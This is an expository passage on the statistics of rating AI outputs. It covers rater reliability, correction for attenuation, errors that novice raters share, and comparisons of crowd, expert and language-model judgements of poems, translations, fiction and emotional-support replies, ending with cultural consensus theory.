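A reviewer's strictness can account for a large part of a score. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent's interviews in successive batches. The reviewer's identity helped predict a score far more than the fortnight the recording came from. The agent's average score varied between batches with a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.89 between interviews. Reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. A reviewer could also be strict on the graded questions but lenient about what counted as a fatal flaw.

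A company that replaces half its novice raters in March may see its chatbot's scores rise that month even if the chatbot hasn't changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches. Stemler similarly suggests an overlap of about 30% between judges, even after training has brought them into agreement. With 100 exams, for example, one judge could mark the first 65 and the other the last 65.

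In other settings, strictness hardly matters. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) examined 24 versions of an automatic essay scorer. Differences in strictness between the versions made up less than 0.5% of the variance. The consistency figure was 0.773 and the absolute figure was 0.763. Most of the error came from interactions, meaning different versions favoured different writers.

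The same method works with more than two sources of variation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed the person with four features of the rating procedure, including the model and the prompt template, which gave 31 components to estimate. An interaction that involves the person always counts as error, because it can change who ranks above whom. Effects that don't involve the person count only towards absolute error.

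Once a company has estimated its variance components, it can predict the reliability of rating designs it hasn't tried. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for writing tests, using data from 30 test-takers, two human raters and seven AI raters. The company could have its 30 novices rate 50 replies and then calculate whether it needs all 30 novices for the other 950.

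### More raters or more outputs

Suppose the company can afford 3,000 novice ratings. It could have 30 novices rate each of 100 replies, or three rate each of 1,000. The first plan is clearly better for anchor outputs, because its scores would have a reliability of 0.84, which is high enough for good anchors. The second plan's scores would have a reliability of 0.35, which is too low, and rating more replies doesn't make any one reply's score more reliable.

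The answer changes if the company wants to know which of two chatbots is more supportive on average. Say it has 3,000 ratings for each chatbot, and the same novices rate both, so that their strictness cancels out. With *n* replies per chatbot and *k* ratings per reply, the sampling variance of one chatbot's average is

0.30/*n* + 1.70/(*nk*)

Because *nk* is 3,000 in both plans, the second term is the same, and the first term shrinks only with more replies. The standard error of the difference between the chatbots is 0.084 with 100 replies rated 30 times each and 0.042 with 1,000 replies rated three times each. If one chatbot is really 0.1 points better, the company will probably miss the difference with the first plan and has a fair chance of detecting it with the second.

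The company can keep three ratings per reply, but it should get them from many different people rather than the same three novices. A novice may prefer the first chatbot's manner, and that preference will affect her ratings of all 1,000 replies. If such preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error is about 0.18 when three novices each rate everything, over four times the figure above. It falls to about 0.07 when 30 novices share the same work.

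Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated two models by drawing their answers from people's real ratings, then randomly changed 30% of the second model's answers. They counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell that the first model was closer to people. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. To compare the models on accuracy, which is how often a model's most common answer matches people's, the test needed 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

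Two other studies recommend more raters per item than most AI developers use. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough for every dataset they tried, on at least one measure. The best way to divide those ratings almost always gave each item more than 10.

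These studies test whether a model's answers to each item resemble people's answers to the same item, so their results need not conflict with the advice to rate more replies when comparing chatbots. If six people in ten find a comment toxic, a good model should call it toxic about six times in ten, and three ratings are too few to check this. In these simulations, the number of ratings per item also sets how many answers each model gives, so increasing it makes the estimates for both people and models more precise. More ratings per item help most with measures that use the whole spread of answers. For accuracy on the toxic comments, the 2026 simulations did best with one rating per comment and more comments.

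Some of the detailed results are unreliable. The toxicity data have only five raters per comment, so a simulation with 20 ratings per comment reuses the same five people. When Pandita and colleagues cut another dataset from 123 raters to five, its results started to look like those for the toxic comments. They acknowledge that the small number of raters may explain the pattern.

A company choosing between automatic graders is in a situation closer to these simulations than to the comparison of two chatbots, at least if it wants the grader to reproduce how divided people are about a reply. If it only needs to know which chatbot has the higher average rating, it should spend its money on more replies.

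### Correcting a correlation for random error

When the company compares the novices' key with the counsellors', random error in both makes them look less alike than they are. The novices' average has a reliability of 0.84 and the counsellors' has 0.71. If both groups perceive exactly the same standard and there is no shared error, the expected correlation between the keys is √(0.84 × 0.71) = 0.77, because random error adds to the variance of each key but not to their covariance. In this case, a correlation of 0.77 would not show that novices understand support only roughly.

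The correction for attenuation reverses the calculation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one key × reliability of the other)

If the keys correlate at 0.70 on the 50 shared replies, the corrected figure is 0.70/0.77 = 0.91. This estimates how closely the average ratings of an unlimited number of novices would match those of an unlimited number of counsellors. But the company's key will come from only 30 novices and will still contain error. To estimate how well this key matches the expert standard, the company should correct only for the counsellors' error, which gives 0.70/√0.71 = 0.83.

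Legree and colleagues applied the full correction to the Army's test for supervisors. The experts' average ratings of the 198 responses correlated 0.72 with the test-takers' average ratings, above the 0.40 to 0.60 the researchers had hoped for. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation to 0.95.

Dividing the uncorrected correlation, 0.72, by the corrected one, 0.95, gives 0.76. This is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so the product is about 0.57. The average of the 193 test-takers was probably very reliable. If its reliability was 0.98, the experts' was about 0.59. Nearly all of the correction therefore comes from the small group of experts.

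The 0.95 therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the experts' reliability. If that reliability was really 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.87. If it was 0.50, the result would be 1.03, which is impossible for a real correlation and suggests that the correction was too large. The 0.72 also has sampling error. If the 198 responses were independent, the true value could lie between about 0.65 and 0.78, but they weren't, since they were grouped under 49 scenarios. The evidence supports a strong relationship between the two keys, but not a figure as exact as 0.95.

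### How closely non-experts have matched experts

Larger groups of experts need less correction. Legree and colleagues compiled results from two tests that used such groups. One measures the supervisory skills of senior enlisted soldiers, with 362 possible actions across 71 scenarios. The other is the MSCEIT, a widely used test of emotional intelligence, whose expert key comes from members of a society for research on emotions.

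| Test | Experts | Non-experts | Correlation between keys | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | A few | 193 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sergeants | 88 | 1,891 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| MSCEIT | 21 | 2,112 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how similarly the two keys scored the people who took the test. Its values are higher because a person's score adds up many answers, so differences between the keys partly cancel. They don't cancel this way when a company grades single replies.

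The sergeants' test is the most informative of the three about the real gap between experts and non-experts. Even if two experts' ratings correlated only 0.20, the average of 88 experts would have a reliability of 0.96. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation of 0.89 only to 0.91. So there seems to be a difference between the groups that more raters wouldn't remove, and the estimate of 0.95 for supervisors may be somewhat too high. The people who took the sergeants' test were probably familiar with Army life, which would make them intermediate raters.

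A correlation of 0.9 is high, but it allows noticeable errors on single replies. If counsellors' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a key that correlates 0.9 with them will typically miss by about half a point, even after the company has converted the key to the counsellors' scale. That is accurate enough to separate a warm reply from a dismissive one, but not to decide whether a reply scoring 4.9 would get a 5 from the counsellors.

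On the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, experts agreed with one another more than non-experts did. Their average kappa was 0.43, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 in two samples of test-takers. This is what one would expect if expertise mostly reduces random error without changing the average. However, expert agreement was still only moderate, and people may reasonably doubt that experts know better about emotional intelligence.

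Adding novices beyond 30 does little to bring the crowd's key closer to the experts'. With a single-rater reliability of 0.15, going from 30 to 40 novices raises the average's correlation with its own true score from 0.92 to 0.94, and doubling the crowd to 80 raises it to only 0.97. If a crowd's agreement with experts levels off well below 1, the main reason is either noise in the experts' key or errors the novices share, rather than random error in the crowd.

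Choosing novices carefully may help more than hiring extra ones. Moffit needed only half as many crowd members after selecting them, so the company might get more from 20 careful novices than from 30 careless ones. Selection could also make the crowd less varied, in which case its members may share more errors.

The company can also check agreement on each reply with the average deviation index, which measures how far the raters' scores are, on average, from their mean. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains that such measures show which replies people disagree about, while an intraclass correlation gives one figure for the whole set. In the table of students' ratings, reply 1 got a 2, a 1 and a 3, so the average distance from its mean of 2 is 0.67. Reply 2 got a 1 and two 4s, so its mean is 3 and the average distance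 is 1.33. A company shouldn't use reply 2 as an anchor until it knows why student A disliked it. The index depends on the length of the scale, so values from five-point and seven-point scales can't be compared directly.

Most of the Army evidence comes from people who developed the method. The chapter by Legree and colleagues has four authors, three of whom worked at the Army's research institute, and it openly aims to make a case for consensus keys. Legree and colleagues reported the datasets with many experts that they knew of, without running a systematic search, and the sergeants' results came from a conference paper and a personal communication. The third dataset, which compares cadets with colonels, agrees with the rest. This doesn't make the correlations wrong, but someone looking for failures might have found more.

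Some evidence for consensus keys doesn't involve experts. Soldiers whose answers about safe driving speeds were closer to the average answer had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20, so the average answer evidently contained some knowledge about driving. The correlations are small, but Legree and colleagues point out that hardly any measure of ability predicts crashes well.

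### What the successful cases have in common

The tests on which non-experts did well mostly concern common social knowledge. Nearly everyone has had a boss, calmed an angry colleague or misread a friend's face. Emotional support also draws on this kind of knowledge, which is encouraging for the company. Non-experts have done worse in fields with conventions that outsiders don't know. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the novices who rated students' poems were reliable as a group but disagreed with the poets.

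The tests also had fixed response options, written in advance, and a good test includes some that are plainly bad. Raters can easily agree about those, which raises the correlation between the keys. But the 1,000 replies come from one chatbot, which may seldom say anything terrible. If the replies' variance component is therefore 0.10 instead of 0.30, the reliability of 30 novices falls from 0.84 to 0.64. Shared errors also matter more when the real differences are small. A key that correlates 0.9 with experts over responses ranging from cruel to wise may do much worse at choosing between two decent ones.

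The company can check for this by comparing the spread of its replies with the spread in the study it relies on. Adding bad replies to the set would raise the correlation without making the key more accurate on the good ones. It is more honest to calculate the correlation separately for the replies the company finds difficult.

Finally, raters compared the options with one another. Each scenario on the supervisors' test had three to five responses, so raters could see that asking an employee what went wrong was better than shouting at him, and they didn't have to decide how good either response was on an absolute scale. A novice who rates 1,000 replies to 1,000 different messages has to decide whether a reply to a bereaved man is better than a reply to a woman who failed an exam, and her idea of a 5 may drift as she goes. The company could instead have its chatbot write four replies to each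 of 250 messages and show raters all four together.

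## Errors that novices share

Showing novices several replies side by side should make their scores more consistent, but they may still consistently prefer the wrong reply. Suppose a woman writes that her brother missed their father's funeral. One reply is "I'm so sorry, that must be incredibly hard. Stay strong, brighter days are coming!" Another is "He didn't even ring. What was that day like for you?" Most novices might prefer the first because it is warm and polished, while counsellors prefer the second because it lets her talk. The argument for a consensus key holds only if such shared errors are negligible, and in several studies they were large.

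### How a shared error limits a key

To work out how much damage a shared error can do, we can give it a weight of its own in the model of a single rating:

rating = *a* × (expert standard) + *b* × (shared error) + private error

The weight of the expert standard is *a*, which was *c* in the earlier model. This model leaves out the constant for leniency because it doesn't affect a correlation. The standard and the shared error each have a variance of 1 across the replies. They are uncorrelated, since any part of the novices' common taste that follows the counsellors' scores counts towards *a*. Private error is the same as the rater's own error in the earlier model.

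Averaging still reduces the variance of the private error from *E* to *E*/*k*, so the average of *k* novices correlates with the expert standard at

*a* / √(*a*² + *b*² + *E*/*k*)

As *k* grows, this approaches *a* / √(*a*² + *b*²) but can't pass it.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.3 and the total variance of a rating is 1. The standard then accounts for 0.16 of the variance, the shared error for 0.09 and private error for the other 0.75. The correlation between any two novices' ratings is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, because the shared error makes them agree just as the standard does.

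| Number of novices | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the expert standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The 30 novices' key correlates only 0.76 with the standard, despite its high reliability of 0.91. Without the error the novices share, the correlation would be √0.91 = 0.95. Adding more novices cannot raise it above 0.80, whereas a key from three counsellors, each with the reliability of 0.45 assumed earlier, would reach 0.84.

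You can't detect the problem from the novices' ratings alone, because different values of *a* and *b* can give the same reliability. A correlation of 0.25 between novices could also arise if *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 0, and then a large enough crowd would match the standard perfectly. It could also arise if *a* were 0 and *b* were 0.5, and then the key would be unrelated to the standard.

The company needs some ratings from counsellors to tell these cases apart. The correlation between the two keys, corrected for random error in both, estimates the ceiling. Its square, 0.80² = 0.64 in this example, is the share of the novices' common judgement that comes from the expert standard.

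The company can raise the ceiling by recruiting people who make different mistakes. Suppose it replaces 15 of the 30 novices with people from another group, whose shared error is as large but unrelated to the first group's. The variance that shared error adds to the average rating halves to 0.045, so the average correlates 0.4/√(0.16 + 0.045 + 0.025) = 0.83 with the standard. These 30 people do better than an unlimited number from either group alone. But the gain depends on the two errors being unrelated, so recruiting on two websites would achieve little if the people on both like exclamation marks.

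### Poems, stories and news summaries

The poetry study by Kaufman and colleagues is close to the worst case. In it, 106 college students rated the creativity of the same 205 poems as the ten poets, using their own sense of what is creative. The students' average ratings were more reliable than the poets' (0.935 versus 0.832), but the two sets of averages correlated at only 0.216. Correcting for random error raises this to about 0.25, whereas the same correction raised the correlation for the Army's test for supervisors to 0.95. The square of 0.25 is about 0.06, so the poets' standard accounted for only about 6% of what the students' ratings had in common.

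The students' disagreement with the poets seems a bigger problem than their inconsistency, which Kaufman and colleagues emphasize. Ten students would have a reliability of only 0.575. A researcher can fix that by recruiting more students, as Kaufman and colleagues did with 106, but the students would still disagree with the poets.

The students also gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 6. The poets may have been used to better poems. But the gap is hard to interpret, because the instructions asked for roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would have given every rater an average of about 3.5. The paper's table also lists a highest student average of 6.88 for a poem, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6. If some students used a longer scale, the correlation would probably still hold, but the mistake is a reason to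 replicate the result.

*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), the nearest study to a replication, found much stronger agreement between students and experts. It compared student ratings of 203 short stories, which students had written in ten minutes, with the ratings of ten published writers. The story writers and student raters match those of the poetry study in number, age and sex, so they were probably the same people. The correlation between students and experts was 0.71, or 0.77 after correction. The corrected figure means that the experts' standard accounted for about 59% of the students' common judgement.

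The students' reliability was 0.925 for the stories, very slightly lower than for the poems. Someone with only the students' ratings would have had no reason to trust the story scores but not the poem scores.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, since far more people read fiction than poetry. It may also be easier to tell good from bad among stories written in ten minutes than among poems of fewer than 17 syllables. The experts found the stories easier to judge too. The reliabilities imply a correlation of about 0.55 between two experts on the stories and 0.33 between two poets on the poems. Both explanations are fairly encouraging for non-expert ratings of emotional support, which nearly everyone has given and received. Even so, Kaufman and colleagues consider 0.71 too low for students to replace experts, and want about 0.90 when the scores of individual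 works matter.

Novices may also share experts' standards on one criterion but not another. In a 1996 study cited by Kaufman and colleagues, experts and interested non-experts rated students' art. The two groups' scores correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or overall quality.

One can estimate shared error from single ratings when a dataset has several novice and several expert raters. If novices and experts perceived the same standard and no raters shared errors, agreement between a novice and an expert should be about the square root of the product of agreement among novices and agreement among experts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports the figures needed for this comparison for a collection of machine-written news summaries, each scored from 1 to 5 by three experts and five crowd workers.

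For relevance, meaning whether a summary picks out the article's main points, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 among the experts and about 0.5 among the crowd workers. If both groups had applied the same standard, agreement between them should have been about 0.45, but it was 0.25. For factual consistency, the experts' alpha was 0.80, and agreement between the groups was below 0.25 instead of the expected 0.63 or so. The crowd workers evidently shared a standard that differed from the experts'. The calculation is rough because it treats alpha as a correlation.

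### Ratings of emotional support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for the company, and its results are discouraging. It examined 200 text conversations in which one person described a trouble and another tried to help, with 50 conversations from each of four collections. Each collection had its own framework, or set of questions for raters, with 21 questions in all. These ranged from whether a reply was easy to understand to how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Three communication experts and three language models answered every question in the relevant framework, and the study compared their answers with those of crowd workers.

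| Ratings compared | Median weighted kappa over 21 questions |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Experts with a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| Experts with the crowd | 0.33 |

Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's figure as 0.33 in their results and as 0.20 in their discussion. The median of the 21 values in their table is 0.33, so the 0.20 appears to be a mistake.

The crowd did well at judging whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. Its kappa with the experts was 0.70, while the median for the three pairs of experts was 0.53. It also matched or beat the typical pair of experts on fluency, relevance and whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, although the experts agreed poorly with each other about fluency and understanding. The crowd did much worse at judging how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice, where its kappa was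 0.33 and the experts' was 0.69. This matters to a company whose rubric gives a weight of 0.3 to holding back advice.

Some of the crowd's disagreement with the experts was probably random error, because few people rated each conversation. One collection had one crowd rating per reply, another had two, a third had two to four, and the last had up to 11, with a median of three. If a single novice's ratings have a reliability of 0.15, the average of three novices' ratings correlates only 0.59 with the standard, even if the novices share no errors. Kumar and colleagues conclude that pooling the crowd's ratings doesn't close the gap, but they had too few ratings per conversation to show how closely the average of 30 novices would match the experts.

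However, a shortage of raters can't explain the crowd's generosity. The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. The crowd also seems to have been more generous to some replies than to others, and converting the scores would not correct that. For example, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought the remark validated her emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding.

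In one collection, 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive had at least one crowd worker who saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair, since 11 crowd workers are more likely to produce an odd reading than three experts. But if most novices mistake dismissiveness for sympathy, averaging their ratings won't correct the error.

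The experts' agreement is harder to judge. All three co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may have agreed more than unconnected counsellors would. But researchers in this field usually train raters together until they agree, and these experts had only a brief overview. The language model's advantage over the crowd also comes partly from preparation. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication and three examples with experts' scores, while most of the crowd workers had much less help.

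For one collection, Kumar and colleagues also compared the crowd's and experts' ratings with those of the people who had described their troubles. These people had rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts' ratings. On the same six questions, the crowd agreed with the experts at between 0.14 and 0.20. A shared error, as judged against the expert counsellors' ratings, may therefore reflect knowledge of how a reply feels to the person who receives it.

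Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into the agreement between the crowd and the people seeking support. The people seeking support mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it seemed rude to mark down someone who tried to help, and the crowd may have been generous for the same reason. Similar generosity in both groups would raise weighted kappa, so a correlation would be a better test.

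### Crowds and professional translators

Machine translation researchers met this problem earlier. Crowd workers once supplied many of the ratings used to pick the best system, and they tended to be lenient. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an 11-language project in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did for every language pair.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found that crowd raters also ranked translations differently from professionals, which leniency alone wouldn't cause. Both groups scored translations from a 2020 competition, including some by people, on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and their top-rated machine 4.03. The crowd gave the human translations 5.09 and 5.03, and its top-rated machine 5.11. The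 crowd supplied only one rating per sentence, but with 2,000 sentences, random error is unlikely to have hidden a gap as large as the one the professionals saw.

The crowd did better from English to German, where it ranked two ordinary human translations highest. Linguists had produced a third human translation by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. The professionals gave it 4.32, well above the best machine's 3.95, but the crowd ranked it fifth out of ten, behind two machines. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the original. If so, a second crowd would probably have marked down the same translation.

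Machine translation has improved greatly since 2020, so the rankings themselves are out of date. More recent evidence suggests the gap between professionals and other raters depends partly on how the raters work. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each of 300 passages. Professional linguists marked every error and its severity, and the researchers turned these marks into scores. Native Russian speakers with good English but no translation training followed the same procedure.

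The researchers then checked how often each kind of rater picked the same translation of a pair as a professional had. Another professional agreed 75.3% of the time. The untrained raters agreed 68.0% of the time when they worked on the two translations together and 65.0% when they worked on them separately. People who had rated the translations for the annual competition, by a simpler procedure, agreed only 42.7% of the time. This is worse than chance, perhaps because they found only 12% of the errors that the professionals marked, which would have left many pairs tied.

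The untrained raters had both a more detailed procedure and a verified level of English, so it isn't clear which helped more. Still, the company could cheaply ask its novices to underline what is wrong with a reply before they score it. Freitag and colleagues believe that translators who must point to an error are less likely to penalise a translation just for being free. A novice who dislikes "He didn't even ring. What was that day like for you?" might find nothing in it to underline. But underlining won't help with faults that novices can't see, such as the failure to ask a question when a man has hinted that he may harm himself.

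### What novices attend to instead

If novices agree with one another but not with experts, they must be responding to something else in the outputs, and studies of fiction offer some of the best clues to what it is. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and writers from leading university writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors. Readers then chose the better written of two passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The 28 trained readers came from the same writing programmes, and the 516 general readers had college degrees but no such training.

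In the first experiment, the models' prompt included sample passages by the author. The published odds ratios imply that the trained readers chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. Nineteen general readers judged each pair, for 2,850 quality judgements in all, so their preference was not due to chance. As a group, they had the opposite preference to the trained readers, although any two general readers agreed only slightly more than chance about which passage in a pair was better.

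The trained readers seem to have disliked signs of AI writing. They chose a passage less often the more confidently a detection program classed it as AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The general readers didn't penalise such passages.

In the second experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues further trained a model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The detection program now caught only 3% of the AI passages, and clichés no longer had a measurable effect. Both groups preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

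The passages had changed between the two experiments, and most of the faults that only trained readers minded were gone. The general readers had not become better judges. So if the company finds that its novices agree with its counsellors about one chatbot's replies, it can't assume they will agree about the next chatbot's. A new model may have a fault that novices overlook, such as agreeing with everything the person says. Or it may lack such a fault that the old one had, and then the novices' key will look better.

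The trained readers may also have shared an error. They had written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have favoured the style that writing programmes teach. The AI models in the first experiment also date from 2024, and newer ones may produce fewer clichés from a prompt alone.

General readers' explanations of their choices suggest that they value polish. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), they often praised a passage because it "flows well", was better organised or was easier to follow. Experts' reasons were more often similar to each other's, such as that a passage explained too much. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar difference for very short stories in Spanish, where occasional readers cared more about readability, entertainment and emotional effect than about form. In *The Reader is the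 Metric* (2025), a group of mostly lay readers valued rich language as well as accessibility.

Polish distorts a ranking only if some outputs have more of it than others. Nearly all of the company's 1,000 replies are probably fluent and well organised, since a language model wrote them. Novices who reward polish may give almost every reply a 5 or a 6. That would make their scores too high without changing the order much, but would leave little room to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one.

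Novices may also reward good intentions when they grade emotional support. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd gave supporters credit for meaning well, while the experts judged the words. In one conversation, the supporter told a lonely person, "I reconnected with an old friend." A crowd worker cited this as a sign of strong understanding, presumably because the supporter was trying to help. The experts saw only weak understanding in the reply, and cited instead the remark that being alone is difficult. Chatbots nearly always sound well-meaning, so this habit could raise the scores of many poor replies.

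Kumar and colleagues offer two other explanations. Earlier research found that most people write only moderately empathic messages when they try to comfort someone, so they may not recognise a better one. Or the crowd workers may have made less effort than the experts. Choosing more careful novices would help with a lack of effort, but it wouldn't help them recognise a kind of reply they would never write themselves.

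The company can test for some of these habits. It could take 40 replies and make a second version of each by adding a warm but empty opening, such as "Thank you so much for sharing this with me." For each reply, half the novices would see the original and half the longer version. If the added sentence raises the average score by half a point, novices are rewarding it. The three counsellors could mark a few of the same pairs to show whether they reward it too. This kind of experiment can only find habits that the company has thought to look for.

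## Intermediate raters, language models and weighted averages

A company can't test its novices for every bad habit they might have. It could instead rely on its 10 counselling students, or keep all its raters and give more weight to those who seem to judge well. Either plan will improve the key only if the company can tell which raters are better and those raters don't make the errors that the others share.

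### How ratings change with experience

The case for using students comes partly from the Army's research. After collecting more data, Legree and colleagues proposed that people gain expertise in two stages. First, as novices become intermediate raters, their average rating moves to the experts' average. Then further experience mainly reduces the scatter of individual ratings around that average. If so, a large enough group of intermediate raters will reproduce the experts' average, while a group of novices may not.

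The main evidence comes from a test of practical leadership knowledge, on which soldiers rated possible responses to problems that Army leaders face. The experts were 50 lieutenant colonels with an average of 18 years' service. The least experienced group was 355 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The cadets' key correlated 0.96 with the lieutenant colonels' key, which is higher than on any of the Army's other tests. Lieutenants, captains and majors gave similar results.

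Legree and colleagues also made separate keys from the cadets who scored highest and lowest on the test:

| Cadets | Correlation with the colonels | Slope | Average where the colonels gave a 2 | Average where the colonels gave an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.85 | 0.31 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

The slope is how many points a group's average rises for each one-point rise in the colonels' average. The last two columns come from the lines in the chapter's graph, which have slightly lower slopes of 0.94 and 0.30. When the colonels' averages for a bad response and a good one were six points apart, the bottom quarter's were only 1.8 points apart, though the bottom quarter still put the responses in much the same order.

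Guessing would produce this pattern. Suppose 30% of the bottom quarter's ratings matched the colonels' and the other 70% were guesses that averaged 5.7, regardless of the response. The guesses would pull every average towards 5.7 and reduce the slope to 0.3. With nearly 90 people in the group, the guesses would average about the same for each response, so the responses would stay in the same order. Cadets who avoided the ends of the scale would also flatten the slope, so a low slope doesn't prove that people guessed.

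A flat slope matters most when a company sets a pass mark. If the pass mark were 7, the bottom quarter's key would fail every response, since even one that the colonels rated 9 would get only about 6.7. The company could stretch the scores back out, but this would also stretch any random error left in them.

Choosing the best cadets didn't improve the key. The top quarter's ratings correlated 0.95 with the colonels', compared with 0.96 for all 355 cadets'. The comparison even favours the top quarter, because a cadet's score measures how closely their ratings match the key. Sorting cadets by that score guarantees that the top quarter will resemble the colonels more than the bottom quarter does. The bottom quarter's correlation of 0.85 is therefore impressive.

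These results are weaker evidence about true novices. Legree and colleagues count the cadets as novices because they had hardly any experience of the Army, but acknowledge that the cadets already knew something about authority, obedience and caring for others. The cadets may therefore have passed the first stage before they arrived. The students who rated poems evidently had not passed it, since their averages were reliable but barely correlated with the poets'. A company can't use the two-stage account to tell in advance which kind of novice it has hired.

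### When students are better than novices

If all errors were random, the company would have little reason to prefer its students. With the single-rater reliabilities assumed earlier, 10 students together have a reliability of 0.81 and 30 novices together have 0.84. The students are better only if they share less error than the novices do.

Suppose each novice's rating has a weight of 0.4 on the expert standard and 0.3 on a shared liking for polish, as in the earlier example, while each student's has 0.55 on the standard and only 0.1 on polish. The average of the 30 novices then correlates 0.76 with the standard, and the average of the 10 students correlates 0.89. If the company pools all 40 people and counts them equally, the correlation is 0.84, which is worse than using the students alone, because the novices' ratings are more affected by the shared liking for polish.

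The company would do better to give the students more weight. But in practice it doesn't know these numbers, and it may not be able to sort its raters by training. Some novices may be excellent judges, and some students may not be paying attention.

### Estimating competence from agreement

Anthropologists have a similar problem. When people in a Guatemalan town disagree about which diseases are contagious, an anthropologist knows neither the local belief nor who knows it best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers, an approach called cultural consensus theory.

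The theory assumes that each question has one right answer for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that a person's chance of knowing the answer, called their competence *D*, is the same for every question. People who don't know an answer guess.

Suppose two raters say whether each of a set of replies is supportive. Both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer half the time. The probability that they agree is therefore

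*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2

Rearranging this gives *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*M* − 1, so the product of their competences equals their agreement corrected for guessing. With *L* possible answers instead of two, the corrected agreement is (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

One pair of raters gives a single equation with two unknowns, which we can't solve. Three raters give three equations with three unknowns, which we can. Say that three raters judge 200 replies. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 156 of them, raters 1 and 3 on 140, and raters 2 and 3 on 135. Their rates of agreement are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.675, so the corrected figures are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the two figures that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's competence, squared:

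*D*₁² = (0.56 × 0.40)/0.35 = 0.64

So *D*₁ is 0.8, *D*₂ is 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and *D*₃ is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. With more than three raters, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

The next step is to turn competences into weights. A rater who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 90% of the time, so the odds that any one answer is right are 9 to 1. For the other two raters, the odds are 5.7 to 1 and 3 to 1. Odds from independent raters multiply, so their logarithms add, and each rater's vote should have the weight

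ln[(1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)]

The three weights are 2.20, 1.73 and 1.10. If rater 1 calls a reply supportive and the other two disagree, they outvote rater 1 by 2.83 to 2.20. The margin of 0.64 corresponds to odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 0.65, that the reply is unsupportive. If rater 3's competence were only 0.1, rater 3's weight would be 0.20, and rater 1 would outvote the other two.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence without using the right answers, and these estimates correlated 0.93 with the students' actual results. The weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 questions, missing only a statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, which most of the students wrongly believed. With only four of the students, two of them weak, the method still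 got 37 answers right.

### Checking for a single answer key

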